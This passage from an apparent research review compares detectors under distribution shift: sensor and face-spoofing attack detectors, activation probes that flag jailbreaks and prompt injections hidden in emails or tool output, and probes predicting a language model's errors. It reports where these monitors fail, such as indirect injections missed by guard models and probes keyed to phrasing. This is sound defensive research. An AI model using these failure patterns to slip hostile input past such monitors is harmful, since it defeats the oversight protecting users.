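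### Attacks on water sensors

Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026), in *AquaSense-ICS*, applied the same protocol to sensor readings. They combined eight hours of real recordings with simulated chlorine and turbidity signals, then inserted five kinds of attack:

- Denial of service freezes a reading or drops it.
- False data injection adds an offset.
- Stealthy injection adds an offset but keeps the reading within its normal range.
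- Drift adds a slowly growing error.
- Replay repeats earlier readings.

Two supervised detectors were trained on four attack types at a time and tested on the fifth. An isolation forest was trained only on normal readings. The values are AUROC.

| Withheld attack | Random forest | Logistic regression | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.784 | 0.236 | 0.797 |
| False data injection | 0.883 | 0.933 | 0.919 |
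| Stealthy injection | 0.455 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Drift | 0.741 | 0.453 | 0.618 |
| Replay | 0.359 | 0.556 | 0.524 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

On average, training on other attacks gave the random forest no advantage over the isolation forest. It helped with drift but not with replay. Stealthy injection and replay were hard for all three detectors, which makes sense because both use plausible readings. Logistic regression did far worse than chance on denial of service, perhaps because the other attacks make readings vary more, while denial of service freezes them and makes them vary less.

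These figures are uncertain because the normal test examples come from the last 40% of the record, while the attack examples come from all of it. False data injection occurs only in the first 60%, so its high scores come from comparing early attacks with late normal readings. A change in room temperature between the two periods could make the attacks look easier or harder to detect. The scores for false data injection also come from a single training run and one attack episode, cut into 20 overlapping windows. A fairer test would compare each attack with normal readings from just before and after it.

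Time matters in these data. A random forest predicting a quality rating, not attacks, had a macro-F1 of 0.976 on a random split but 0.341 when it trained on earlier readings and was tested on later ones.

### Face attacks: new methods and new types

Face-recognition systems face physical attacks, such as a printed photograph or a mask, and digital ones, such as a face swap. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, introduced UniAttackData+, which applies 54 attack methods to videos of 2,875 people. They used it for three tests:

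- New people: the detector trains on some people and tests on others, with every attack method in both sets.
- New methods: the detector trains on half of the methods and tests on another 30%. For example, it might train on seven face-swapping programs and test on four others.
- New types: the detector trains on flat physical attacks, edited faces and images with small adversarial changes. It then tests on three-dimensional masks and faces produced by generative models.

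The table gives results for six of the nine detectors. The error rate is the average of the share of real faces rejected and the share of attacks accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | New people | New methods | New types |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPTune | 7.31% | 14.26% | 25.68% |
| FA³-CLIP | 8.26% | 35.81% | 44.44% |
| CLIP | 9.93% | 22.89% | 34.37% |
| CDCN++ | 12.77% | 15.23% | 37.55% |
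| CFPL-FAS | 13.93% | 16.10% | 29.60% |
| CoOp | 14.76% | 43.14% | 72.00% |

All nine detectors did worst on new attack types, but their results on new people did not reliably predict how much worse they would do. FA³-CLIP had the second-lowest error on new people and the second-highest on new methods. CDCN++ rose from sixth place on new people to second on new methods, then did much worse on new types. HiPTune, which Liu and colleagues designed, came first in all three tests, but its error on new types was about 26%.

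The columns differ in more than the novelty of the attacks. In the tests for new methods and new types, the detector trains on all the people, whereas the first test withholds some of them. Masks and generated faces may also be harder to detect, even for a detector trained on them, since Liu and colleagues chose them as the more advanced attacks. Testing the same videos with a detector trained on both types would separate difficulty from novelty.

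Having the same people in the training and test data can inflate a score, as near-copies of network traffic can. *FA³-CLIP* (2025), which introduced the detector of that name, warns that near-perfect results on the older UniAttackData come with this identity leakage, since a detector can benefit from recognising the person. Liu and colleagues list the FA³-CLIP detector's error as 0.36% on that dataset's standard test and 18.81% when physical or digital attacks are withheld from training.

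Other face benchmarks give much lower errors on withheld types. SiW-Mv2 contains 14 kinds of physical attack, and researchers usually train on 13 and test on the remaining one. In *CPG-PAD* (2026), a detector based on CLIP has an average error of 3.03% in this test, and an improved version reaches 1.02%. The improved version still rejects 6.65% of real faces when its threshold lets through only 1% of attacks. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports an average of 3.36% on the same benchmark, with 0.19% on seven of the attack types, so the other seven must average about 6.5%.

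The errors are probably lower because withholding one kind of mask leaves other masks in training, whereas the strictest UniAttackData+ test removes all masks and all generated faces at once. Cameras may also matter. *FMA-Net* (2026), which combines several kinds of image, makes no errors on withheld prints or fake heads in one dataset but does less well on videos replayed on a screen.

A detector trained only on real faces can be the better choice when the available training data covers only a few simple attacks. *Self-supervised Feature Disentanglement and Augmentation Network for One-class Face Anti-spoofing* (2025) compares such an ID-only detector with supervised detectors, trained mostly on prints and replayed videos, on three datasets of three-dimensional masks. The ID-only detector beat all the supervised ones on two datasets and was competitive on the third, the reverse of Zaro's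 result on network traffic.

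## Malicious-prompt probes tested on withheld datasets

Malicious prompts to language models include open requests for something harmful, jailbreaks, which use role-play or similar framing to get past a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which try to override the instructions the model already has. An injection is indirect if it is in an email, web page or tool output that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. A probe can check for all of these with little extra compute because it uses activations the model already computes, and some companies already run probes like this in production. As with network attacks, the aim is to detect malice rather than distribution shift.

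In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) withheld whole datasets of prompts to measure how much ordinary tests overstate these probes' performance. The collection has 18 public datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. It covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, direct and indirect injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless material such as office emails and everyday questions.

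### From a prompt to a score

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. Scoring a prompt takes three steps:

1. Format the prompt as a chat message and run the model on it, without generating a reply.
2. Record the activations after the last layer at the token that ends the user's message. This gives 4,096 numbers, which can reflect the whole prompt because the model lets each token draw on all earlier ones.
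3. Multiply each number by a weight, add up the results with a constant, and convert the total to a probability that the prompt is malicious.

Logistic regression fits the weights and the constant to labelled prompts, and the language model itself stays unchanged.

Fomin calculated the ordinary score using five-fold cross-validation with random splits, and the held-out score by withholding each dataset in turn. One small dataset shares its system prompt with a larger one, so Fomin merged the two, leaving 17 datasets to withhold. The table gives the AUROC over all prompts pooled.

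| Language model | Cross-validation | Datasets withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The paper gives the protocol gap as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores in the last row differ by 16.9. The true gap may be somewhat larger. For each model except Llama, Fomin chose the layer that did best on the withheld datasets, which is a form of oracle selection. The choice of layer matters, since accuracy on withheld datasets ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the layers tried on Llama. About 10% of the prompts, all of them harmless, have exact copies in another dataset. Withholding one dataset leaves those copies in training, which probably makes the withheld score a little too high.

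Six datasets come with official test sets, so their accuracy can be compared directly. The two columns use different prompts from each dataset.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Tested on the same source | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (injections and harmless prompts) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
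| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

### Datasets with only one label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can classify these prompts correctly by recognising their source. If every Enron email is harmless, for example, the probe can learn to give a low score to anything that looks like one. This improves its results on a random split, because the test set also contains Enron emails. Withholding Enron from training prevents the probe from learning this shortcut for the Enron test emails, although it can still learn to recognise the sources of the other single-label datasets.

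Single-label datasets also make the results harder to summarise. AUROC compares malicious prompts with harmless ones, so it is undefined on a dataset that has only one kind. Fomin calculated one AUROC from the pooled scores of all 17 tests, but each test used a different probe, and the probes may score on different scales. Suppose one probe gives a malicious prompt 0.9 and a harmless one 0.6, and another, on its own withheld dataset, gives 0.5 and 0.2. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly and has an AUROC of 1. Pooling the scores makes four malicious-harmless pairs and ranks one of them wrongly, because 0.5 is below 0.6, so the AUROC drops to 0.75.

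The dataset sizes imply that only about 2% of the pairs behind the 0.912 compare two prompts from the same dataset. The other 98% are cross-dataset comparisons, such as whether a password attack scored by one probe ranks above an office email scored by another.

Pooling can also lower the AUROC for a purely statistical reason. Withholding a malicious dataset leaves fewer malicious examples in training, which tends to lower a probe's scores just when it has to rate malicious prompts. Withholding a harmless dataset tends to raise the scores of harmless prompts. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) showed how strong this effect can be when a test withholds one example at a time. On random data, where a fair test gives an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Fomin trained the probes with equal total weight on the two classes,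 which should remove most of this bias but does not otherwise put the probes on a common scale.

Another option is to average the AUROC over the mixed datasets. *Latent Undertow*, mentioned earlier, reports both measures for five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Only seven of its 29 datasets are mixed.

| Probe | Tokens it reads | Pooled AUROC | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The last | 0.796 | 0.814 |
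| Linear, on averaged activations | The last 16 | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| Small network, averaged | All | 0.747 | 0.844 |
| Attention (learns which tokens to weight) | All | 0.810 | 0.918 |
| MultiMax (uses the strongest responses) | All | 0.839 | 0.879 |

The attention probe comes first by the mean but third by the pooled measure, because it ranks prompts well within each dataset but its scores are not on a consistent scale across datasets. The paper compares the attention probe's mean of 0.918 with 0.998 in cross-validation, but the 0.998 belongs to the linear probe, whose mean was 18 points lower at 0.814. Part of that drop may come from the change of measure, since cross-validation includes easy comparisons between datasets and the mean does not.

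The fall is much larger at a strict threshold. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in cross-validation, but an average of 38.9% in the seven mixed datasets when they were withheld. It caught 93.5% in SafeGuard and 0.5% in AgentDojo, a set of attacks on simulated assistants.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) included the datasets that contain only malicious prompts by comparing each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless ones. This gave nine AUROCs instead of four, and on Llama they ranged from 0.800 to 0.983. However, most of these comparisons are again between prompts from different sources. David and Fomin also warn that the probes' scales still differ, so they trust the difference between two methods' AUROCs more than either AUROC alone.

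### Results on mixed datasets only

Fomin also calculated the gap on the six mixed datasets alone. On five of them it averaged 12.5 points, apparently in accuracy, and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. The sixth, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and code, and is 95% malicious. Fomin reports that including it raises the average to 41.1 points, but this does not fit the main results. The probe was right on 63% of BIPIA when it was withheld, so an accuracy gap there could be at most 37 points, too small to raise the average to 41.1.

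The 12.5 points show that testing on single-label datasets does not fully explain the gap. Training on such datasets could still be the cause, since all of them stayed in training. A further test would be to train only on mixed datasets and see if the gap shrinks. Even that might not remove the shortcut completely, because the malicious and harmless halves of a mixed dataset can come from different sources.

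### An unfamiliar format

Accuracy on some withheld datasets is close to 0% or 100%, but neither result is strong evidence of whether a probe detects malice. InjecAgent consists entirely of attacks hidden in the output of tools such as a shopping service. When it was withheld from training, Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught 0%. The full collection of datasets seems to have no harmless conversations with tools, so either probe might classify every prompt in that format the same way.

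The larger collection in *Latent Undertow* includes harmless tool use, with single requests from xLAM and longer conversations from APIGen-MT. The table gives the percentage of each dataset's prompts that each probe classified correctly when that dataset was withheld from training.

| Withheld dataset | Correct label | Linear | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Malicious | 100.0 | 56.1 | 6.6 |
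| xLAM | Harmless | 7.3 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| APIGen-MT | Harmless | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| LLMail (injections in emails) | Malicious | 79.0 | 22.7 | 22.4 |
| Enron | Harmless | 74.5 | 65.1 | 86.8 |

The linear probe flagged every attack in InjecAgent, but also 93% of the harmless requests in xLAM. The MultiMax probe accepted nearly everything in both datasets. This suggests that both probes were reacting largely to the format. Recall on a wholly malicious dataset is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate on a harmless dataset in the same format.

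Some of these failures are due to the cutoff. Both studies flag a prompt if its score is above 0.5, but the best cutoff varied from 0.01 to 0.73 across Fomin's withheld datasets. A probe can also rank prompts poorly. AUROC on BIPIA was only 0.655, so no cutoff would have separated its attacks from benign prompts well.

### Withholding a category of attack

Fomin also ran a stricter test that withheld each category as a whole. Overall accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points and pooled AUROC by 2.8.

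| Category | One dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Almost all the extra loss on attacks is in harmful requests. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests and produce similar activations, so training on one helps the probe detect the other. Training on one dataset of indirect injections seems to help little with the others. The probe caught 9.9 percentage points more of LLMail when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also withheld from training. Similarly, training on labelled anomalies of the wrong kind made some image detectors worse.

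The small change for jailbreaks is harder to interpret. Jayavibhav and Qualifire also contain jailbreaks and appear to have stayed in training as mixed datasets, so the probe may still have been trained on many examples. Datasets within a category can also differ considerably. With only one dataset withheld at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, which is in the same category.

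### Comparison with text-based guards

The usual alternative to a probe is a separate model that reads the text. Fomin compared the Llama probe with two guard models from Meta, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with Llama-3.1-8B itself, which was asked whether each prompt was safe. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's cutoff so that its false positive rate on the wholly harmless datasets matched the other model's. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught.

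| Detector | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

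At a false positive rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many indirect attacks as the probe, although the paper's summary ranks the probe above all three on these attacks. The probe does better at looser cutoffs, except on harmful requests, the main target of Llama Guard. Fomin also counts attacks through tools as a strength, because the two guard models cannot process tool descriptions and the probe caught 87.9% of these attacks at a 3.0% false positive rate. That rate comes from datasets without tools, so it doesn't show how many harmless tool conversations the probe would flag. In *Latent Undertow*, a similar linear probe flagged nearly all harmless tool conversations.

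The comparison is somewhat uneven in other ways. Setting the probe's cutoff required harmless examples from the withheld datasets, and no data could be withheld from the guards because their developers had already trained them. The judge's results depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. In a separate test with four versions of the instructions, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and with the version that caught the most, it also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. At a false positive rate of 3.5%, the judge caught 46% using a version with three worked examples, and the probe caught 68%.

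Text-based detectors can fail on new kinds of attack as badly as probes do. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the cutoffs of three released detectors to flag 1% of one dataset's harmless prompts, then applied the same cutoffs to other data. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. They scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless, so sending only borderline cases to a second check would not have caught them.

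### What the probes learn

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the single-label shortcut. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one malicious dataset, so a prompt's source determined its label. The probes reached at least 98.8% accuracy on new prompts from those two datasets. Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on three other datasets.

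| Test dataset | Correct label | Accuracy across seven language models |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | Harmless | 79–95% |
| HarmBench | Malicious | 0–31% |
| AdvBench | Malicious | 0–43% |

The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points, but some of the drops on Dolly are as small as 4. The probes failed mostly by classifying malicious prompts as harmless. Accuracy was measured at a fixed cutoff on datasets containing only malicious or only harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how well the probes ranked malicious prompts against harmless ones. Fomin's probe, trained on many sources, caught 91% of AdvBench on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 15% and 42% for these probes. The training sets differ in several ways, but the result is consistent with the earlier evidence that varied training data helps.

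To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on the original sources was usually above 95%, so a classifier can easily separate the datasets without understanding the text. This doesn't prove that the probes use the same cues.

In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent, keeping the grammar and length the same, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless prompts, the probes flagged at most 17% of the ones tested. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

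The results are good evidence that these probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary. They don't show that the activations lack information about harm, because nothing in the training data required a probe to use it. The language models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly, which suggests that the information is there. But that test used only ordinary harmless and malicious prompts. Asking the models about the altered prompts, which the probes misclassified, would have been a fairer comparison.

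Fomin looked for the same shortcut in a larger mixture of 18 datasets. A classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 89.1% of the time from the activations, and 96.6% from features produced by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each matches a recognisable concept. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The high accuracy shows that a probe could identify a prompt's source, as Lee and Kang found with images, but it doesn't show that the malicious-prompt probe actually does so.

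### Coefficient retention

To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared a probe's weights before and after withholding each one. If w_j is the weight of feature j with all datasets in training, and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i

Suppose there are three datasets and two features:

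| Weight | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets in training | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Without dataset A | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Without dataset B | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Without dataset C | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Retention | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The two features look equally important in the full probe, but the second gets nearly all its weight from dataset B. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. Among the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. On Llama, the share of these features counted as shortcuts rises from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

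Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were also much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so checking only when they are active would have missed them. One kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was withheld.

A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If B is the only dataset with a certain attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when B is left out of training. When several features carry the same information, the probe can also shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions. Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, and the average AUROC on mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. The paper therefore treats retention as a diagnostic and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

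The autoencoder features didn't generalise consistently better or worse than the original activations. On Llama, their pooled AUROC on withheld datasets was 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the activations, but on Gemma their accuracy was higher, at 76.2% compared with 68.3%. A small neural network on Llama's activations scored only 0.841, so using a more flexible classifier didn't help either.

### Fixes with the same training data

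Fomin tried seven changes to training that might make a probe less dependent on the source. The table gives their effect on overall results on withheld datasets, apparently measured as accuracy.

| Change | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Train the probe's features to hide the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
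| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Remove low-retention features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the attempts came close to closing the gap. The most informative was removing the 16 directions, which raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing random directions made almost no difference overall. Apparently some of the directions that identify a dataset also help to detect malice, which is to be expected in a collection where so many sources have only one label.

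Changing where the probe reads the activations worked somewhat better. *Latent Undertow* proposes adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, applying the probe at the end of that text, and discarding the text before the model replies. This was originally meant to protect the probe from typing errors. About three small errors per message had reduced the share of malicious prompts caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a false positive rate of 1%. With the added text, the probe caught 98.7% despite the errors. On withheld datasets without added errors, the text raised the share caught from 38.9% to 47.2%.

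David and Fomin then varied the added text. Asking Llama to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC on withheld datasets by 3.8 points. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised it by 3.6 points, so the gain in ranking came mostly from asking for any classification. Naming the real classes mattered more at a false positive rate of 1%. There, it raised the average share of malicious messages caught from about 31% to 51%, while using the meaningless labels lowered that share. Gains in AUROC were similar on Gemma and about 1 point or less on Qwen, whose probe was already better.

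### Matched harmless examples

The other approach is to change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tried this with AI agents that use tools in four simulated applications: banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel booking. The probe is trained to detect whether the agent has just read an injection. In the usual data, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations, so they also differ from the attacks in position and length.

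A detector using only seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 on applications withheld from training. This shortcut, like the timestamps in traffic from internet-connected devices, also works on withheld data, so testing on a withheld application does not reveal it.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two kinds of harmless example, one showing the same point in a conversation without the injection and the other containing harmless text formatted like the injection. They also added attacks without that formatting, so that a lack of it would not indicate safety. The table shows results on withheld applications for the same type of classifier with and without these additions. Values are medians over six language models, with a cutoff of 0.5.

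| | Usual data | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged: same moment, no injection | 39% | 6% |
| Flagged: harmless text in the attack's formatting | 81% | 10% |
| Flagged: attack without its usual formatting | 89% | 58% |
| AUROC, attack against the same moment without it | 0.91 | 0.92 |

False alarms fell sharply, but so did detection of unformatted attacks, and the AUROC in the last row barely changed. Much of the improvement on new applications therefore came from lower scores overall, and a higher cutoff could have had the same effect. On new tasks in applications seen in training, the same AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.98, so there the probe had become better at recognising the injection itself.

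## Probes that predict a language model's errors, tested at growing distance

An error probe predicts whether the model's own answer is wrong, unlike a probe for malicious prompts, which predicts something about the user's text. Errors can also be predicted without any training, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to each token in its answer. The product is called the maximum sequence probability, and a low value suggests an error. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. An error probe is worth training only if it predicts errors better than the maximum sequence probability does.

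In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes and compared them with an untrained baseline, using a framework called ProbeDrift. They kept the test questions the same and made the training data less similar to them in steps. On short answers, almost no probe beat the baseline once its training data came from a different source than the test questions.

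### Five training sets for the same test

The table shows the five settings when the test dataset is SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Setting | Training data |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 1,800 other SciQ questions |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, six of question answering and three of summarisation |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 medical questions from MedQUAD |
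| Several datasets, other task | 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets |
| One dataset, other task | 1,800 dialogues to summarise, from SamSum |

Stacey and colleagues tested on six datasets. The reference answers average about 2 words in SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, and about 38 words in PubmedQA and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Every training set has 1,800 examples, so a lower score can't come from having less data.

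To label the answers, they mostly used AlignScore, a separate model that estimates from 0 to 1 how well an answer agrees with the reference. AUROC needs answers that are simply right or wrong, so they used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. To calculate it, they discard the most suspicious answers one by one, track the average correctness of the rest, and take the area A under that curve. Then

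PRR = (A for the detector − A for random order) / (A for the ideal order − A for random order)

so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers, and a probe ranks them, from most to least suspicious, as wrong, right, wrong, right. The share of correct answers is 0.50 with all four kept, then 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, which averages 0.667. The ideal order averages 0.792 and a random one 0.5, so the PRR is 0.167/0.292 = 0.57. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75.

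### Short answers

The table gives the PRR on the three short-answer datasets for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | Same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on middle-layer activations | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| The same on last-layer activations | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
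| Uhead (attention patterns and token probabilities) | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| SATMD (distances from training examples) | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| HUQ-SATMD (SATMD combined with the baseline) | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

On Llama, the middle-layer probe beat the baseline by 0.06 when it was trained on the same dataset it was tested on. It trailed by 0.11 when that dataset was withheld from training, and by at least 0.22 in the other three settings. On Gemma-2-9B, it trailed even when trained on the test dataset, scoring 0.58 against the baseline's 0.64. Across both models, HUQ-SATMD was the only method to beat the baseline when trained on other data. It did so in one setting on Llama, and it uses the baseline's score in its own calculation.

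The baseline scores 0.57 in every column because the test questions are the same in each and it has no training data to change. The constant score therefore doesn't show that the baseline is robust to shift. Its score on Llama varies between datasets, from 0.45 on CoQA to 0.69 on TriviaQA.

The five settings are also not in strict order of difficulty. The middle-layer probe did worse after training on medical questions than after training on summaries, even though the test was also question answering. The gap was largest on CoQA, where the probe scored 0.03 after medical questions and 0.33 after several summarisation datasets. On TriviaQA, however, it did better after medical questions. The medical questions come from MedQUAD, whose answers often run to paragraphs, so their format is far from that of a two-word answer. The settings also vary in how many datasets they mix, which is the only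 difference between the last two.

Chance also affects the main results, because they come from a single training run. Stacey and colleagues repeated part of the experiment five times on three datasets. The probe averaged 0.31 for leave-one-dataset-out and 0.22 after training on another task, compared with 0.36 and 0.30 in the single run. The main table may therefore slightly overstate how well this probe performs under shift.

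The baseline is sometimes weaker. In *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a version that averages the highest token probability over the answer had a mean AUROC of only 0.57 on seven short-answer benchmarks. Averaging may be part of the reason. In ProbeDrift, a score based on average instead of total log-probability had a PRR of 0.20 on SciQ, against 0.58 for the maximum sequence probability, though the two were equal on CoQA and TriviaQA. Several of the seven benchmarks also require a fixed format, such as "Answer: B", and the model can give these tokens high probability even when the letter is wrong. In an extreme case, reported in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), the model writes its answers in a structured data format, so most tokens are punctuation and field names. On tweets, its sequence probability averaged above 0.9 even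 for wrong answers, and counting only the tokens of the extracted names ranked the errors better.

### Long answers

On long answers, neither approach worked outside the training dataset. With Llama, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 on its training dataset to 0.03, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.04 in the other four settings. The maximum sequence probability scored −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma.

Multiplying token probabilities penalises longer answers, whether or not they are right. Twenty tokens with probability 0.95 each give 0.36, and forty give 0.13. The average log-probability, which adjusts for length, also scored near zero, so length is not the only problem. Stacey and colleagues tried nine scores that need no training, including several that compare repeated answers to the same question, and none averaged above 0.10.

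The labels may explain part of the failure. When GPT-5 graded the test answers instead of AlignScore, the same probe scored 0.33 on its own dataset and between 0.08 and 0.14 elsewhere, which is still poor but no longer close to zero. One of the researchers also compared 50 pairs of news summaries by hand. AlignScore's agreement with the researcher was 0.32 and GPT-5's was 0.52, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means full agreement. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, but neither grader is a very reliable standard for long text.

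A long answer can also contain both true and false statements, so a single score averages over both. Srey and colleagues split long answers into separate claims and scored each one. Across eight subject areas, averaged token probability had a mean AUROC of 0.67 on Qwen-3-8B, 0.60 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.65 on Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe on last-layer activations, trained on short benchmark questions, scored 0.58, 0.59 and 0.55. Token probabilities therefore carry some information about errors in long text, at least when each claim is scored separately.

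### Choices that matter mainly under shift

Some design choices barely change a probe's score on its own dataset but change it a lot on new tasks. The table gives the PRR averaged over six language models and three datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA).

| Activations the probe reads | Same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, averaged over the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
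| Last layer, averaged over the answer | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The first column alone gives a developer little reason to prefer the middle layer or to average over tokens. Averaging makes no difference in leave-one-dataset-out testing, where the score is 0.27 with or without it. Its benefit appears only when the task changes. The middle layer is not best for every model. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a layer eight steps later did better in all three settings.

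Stacey and colleagues count the correctness measure used in training as another such choice, but the evidence for this is more mixed. On short answers, they trained one probe on AlignScore labels and another on GPT-5's grades. When AlignScore also graded the test, the two probes' scores differed by at most 0.04 in any setting. When GPT-5 graded the test, the effect was easy to see without any shift. Training on GPT-5's grades instead of AlignScore labels raised the PRR from 0.74 to 0.86 when the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, but only from 0.51 to 0.55 when it was trained on another task.

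On PubmedQA, the conclusion depended on the grader. When GPT-5 graded both the training and test answers, the probe scored 0.69 after training on PubmedQA itself and 0.46 after training on another task. When AlignScore graded the test answers instead, the probe trained on GPT-5's labels scored −0.08 and 0.13, respectively. Any claim that a probe transfers to long answers therefore needs to name the grader.

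The type of classifier mattered less. Replacing the small network with a transformer, or adding or removing layers, changed the leave-one-dataset-out score by at most 0.06. The scores of linear probes depended on the fitting method. After training on another task, a probe fitted by gradient descent had a PRR of 0.26, while one fitted by solving exactly for the best weights had a PRR of 0.05. A linear probe has thousands of weights and only 1,800 examples to fit them, so the exact solution probably fits a lot of noise.

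Compressing the probe's input can help more. Srey and colleagues grouped their seven benchmarks into open, yes/no and multiple-choice questions, then trained linear probes on one dataset and tested them on others. The table gives AUROC for Qwen-3-8B.

| Input to the probe | New dataset, same format | New dataset, other format |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activations at the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
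| Attention to the question relative to the answer so far | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |

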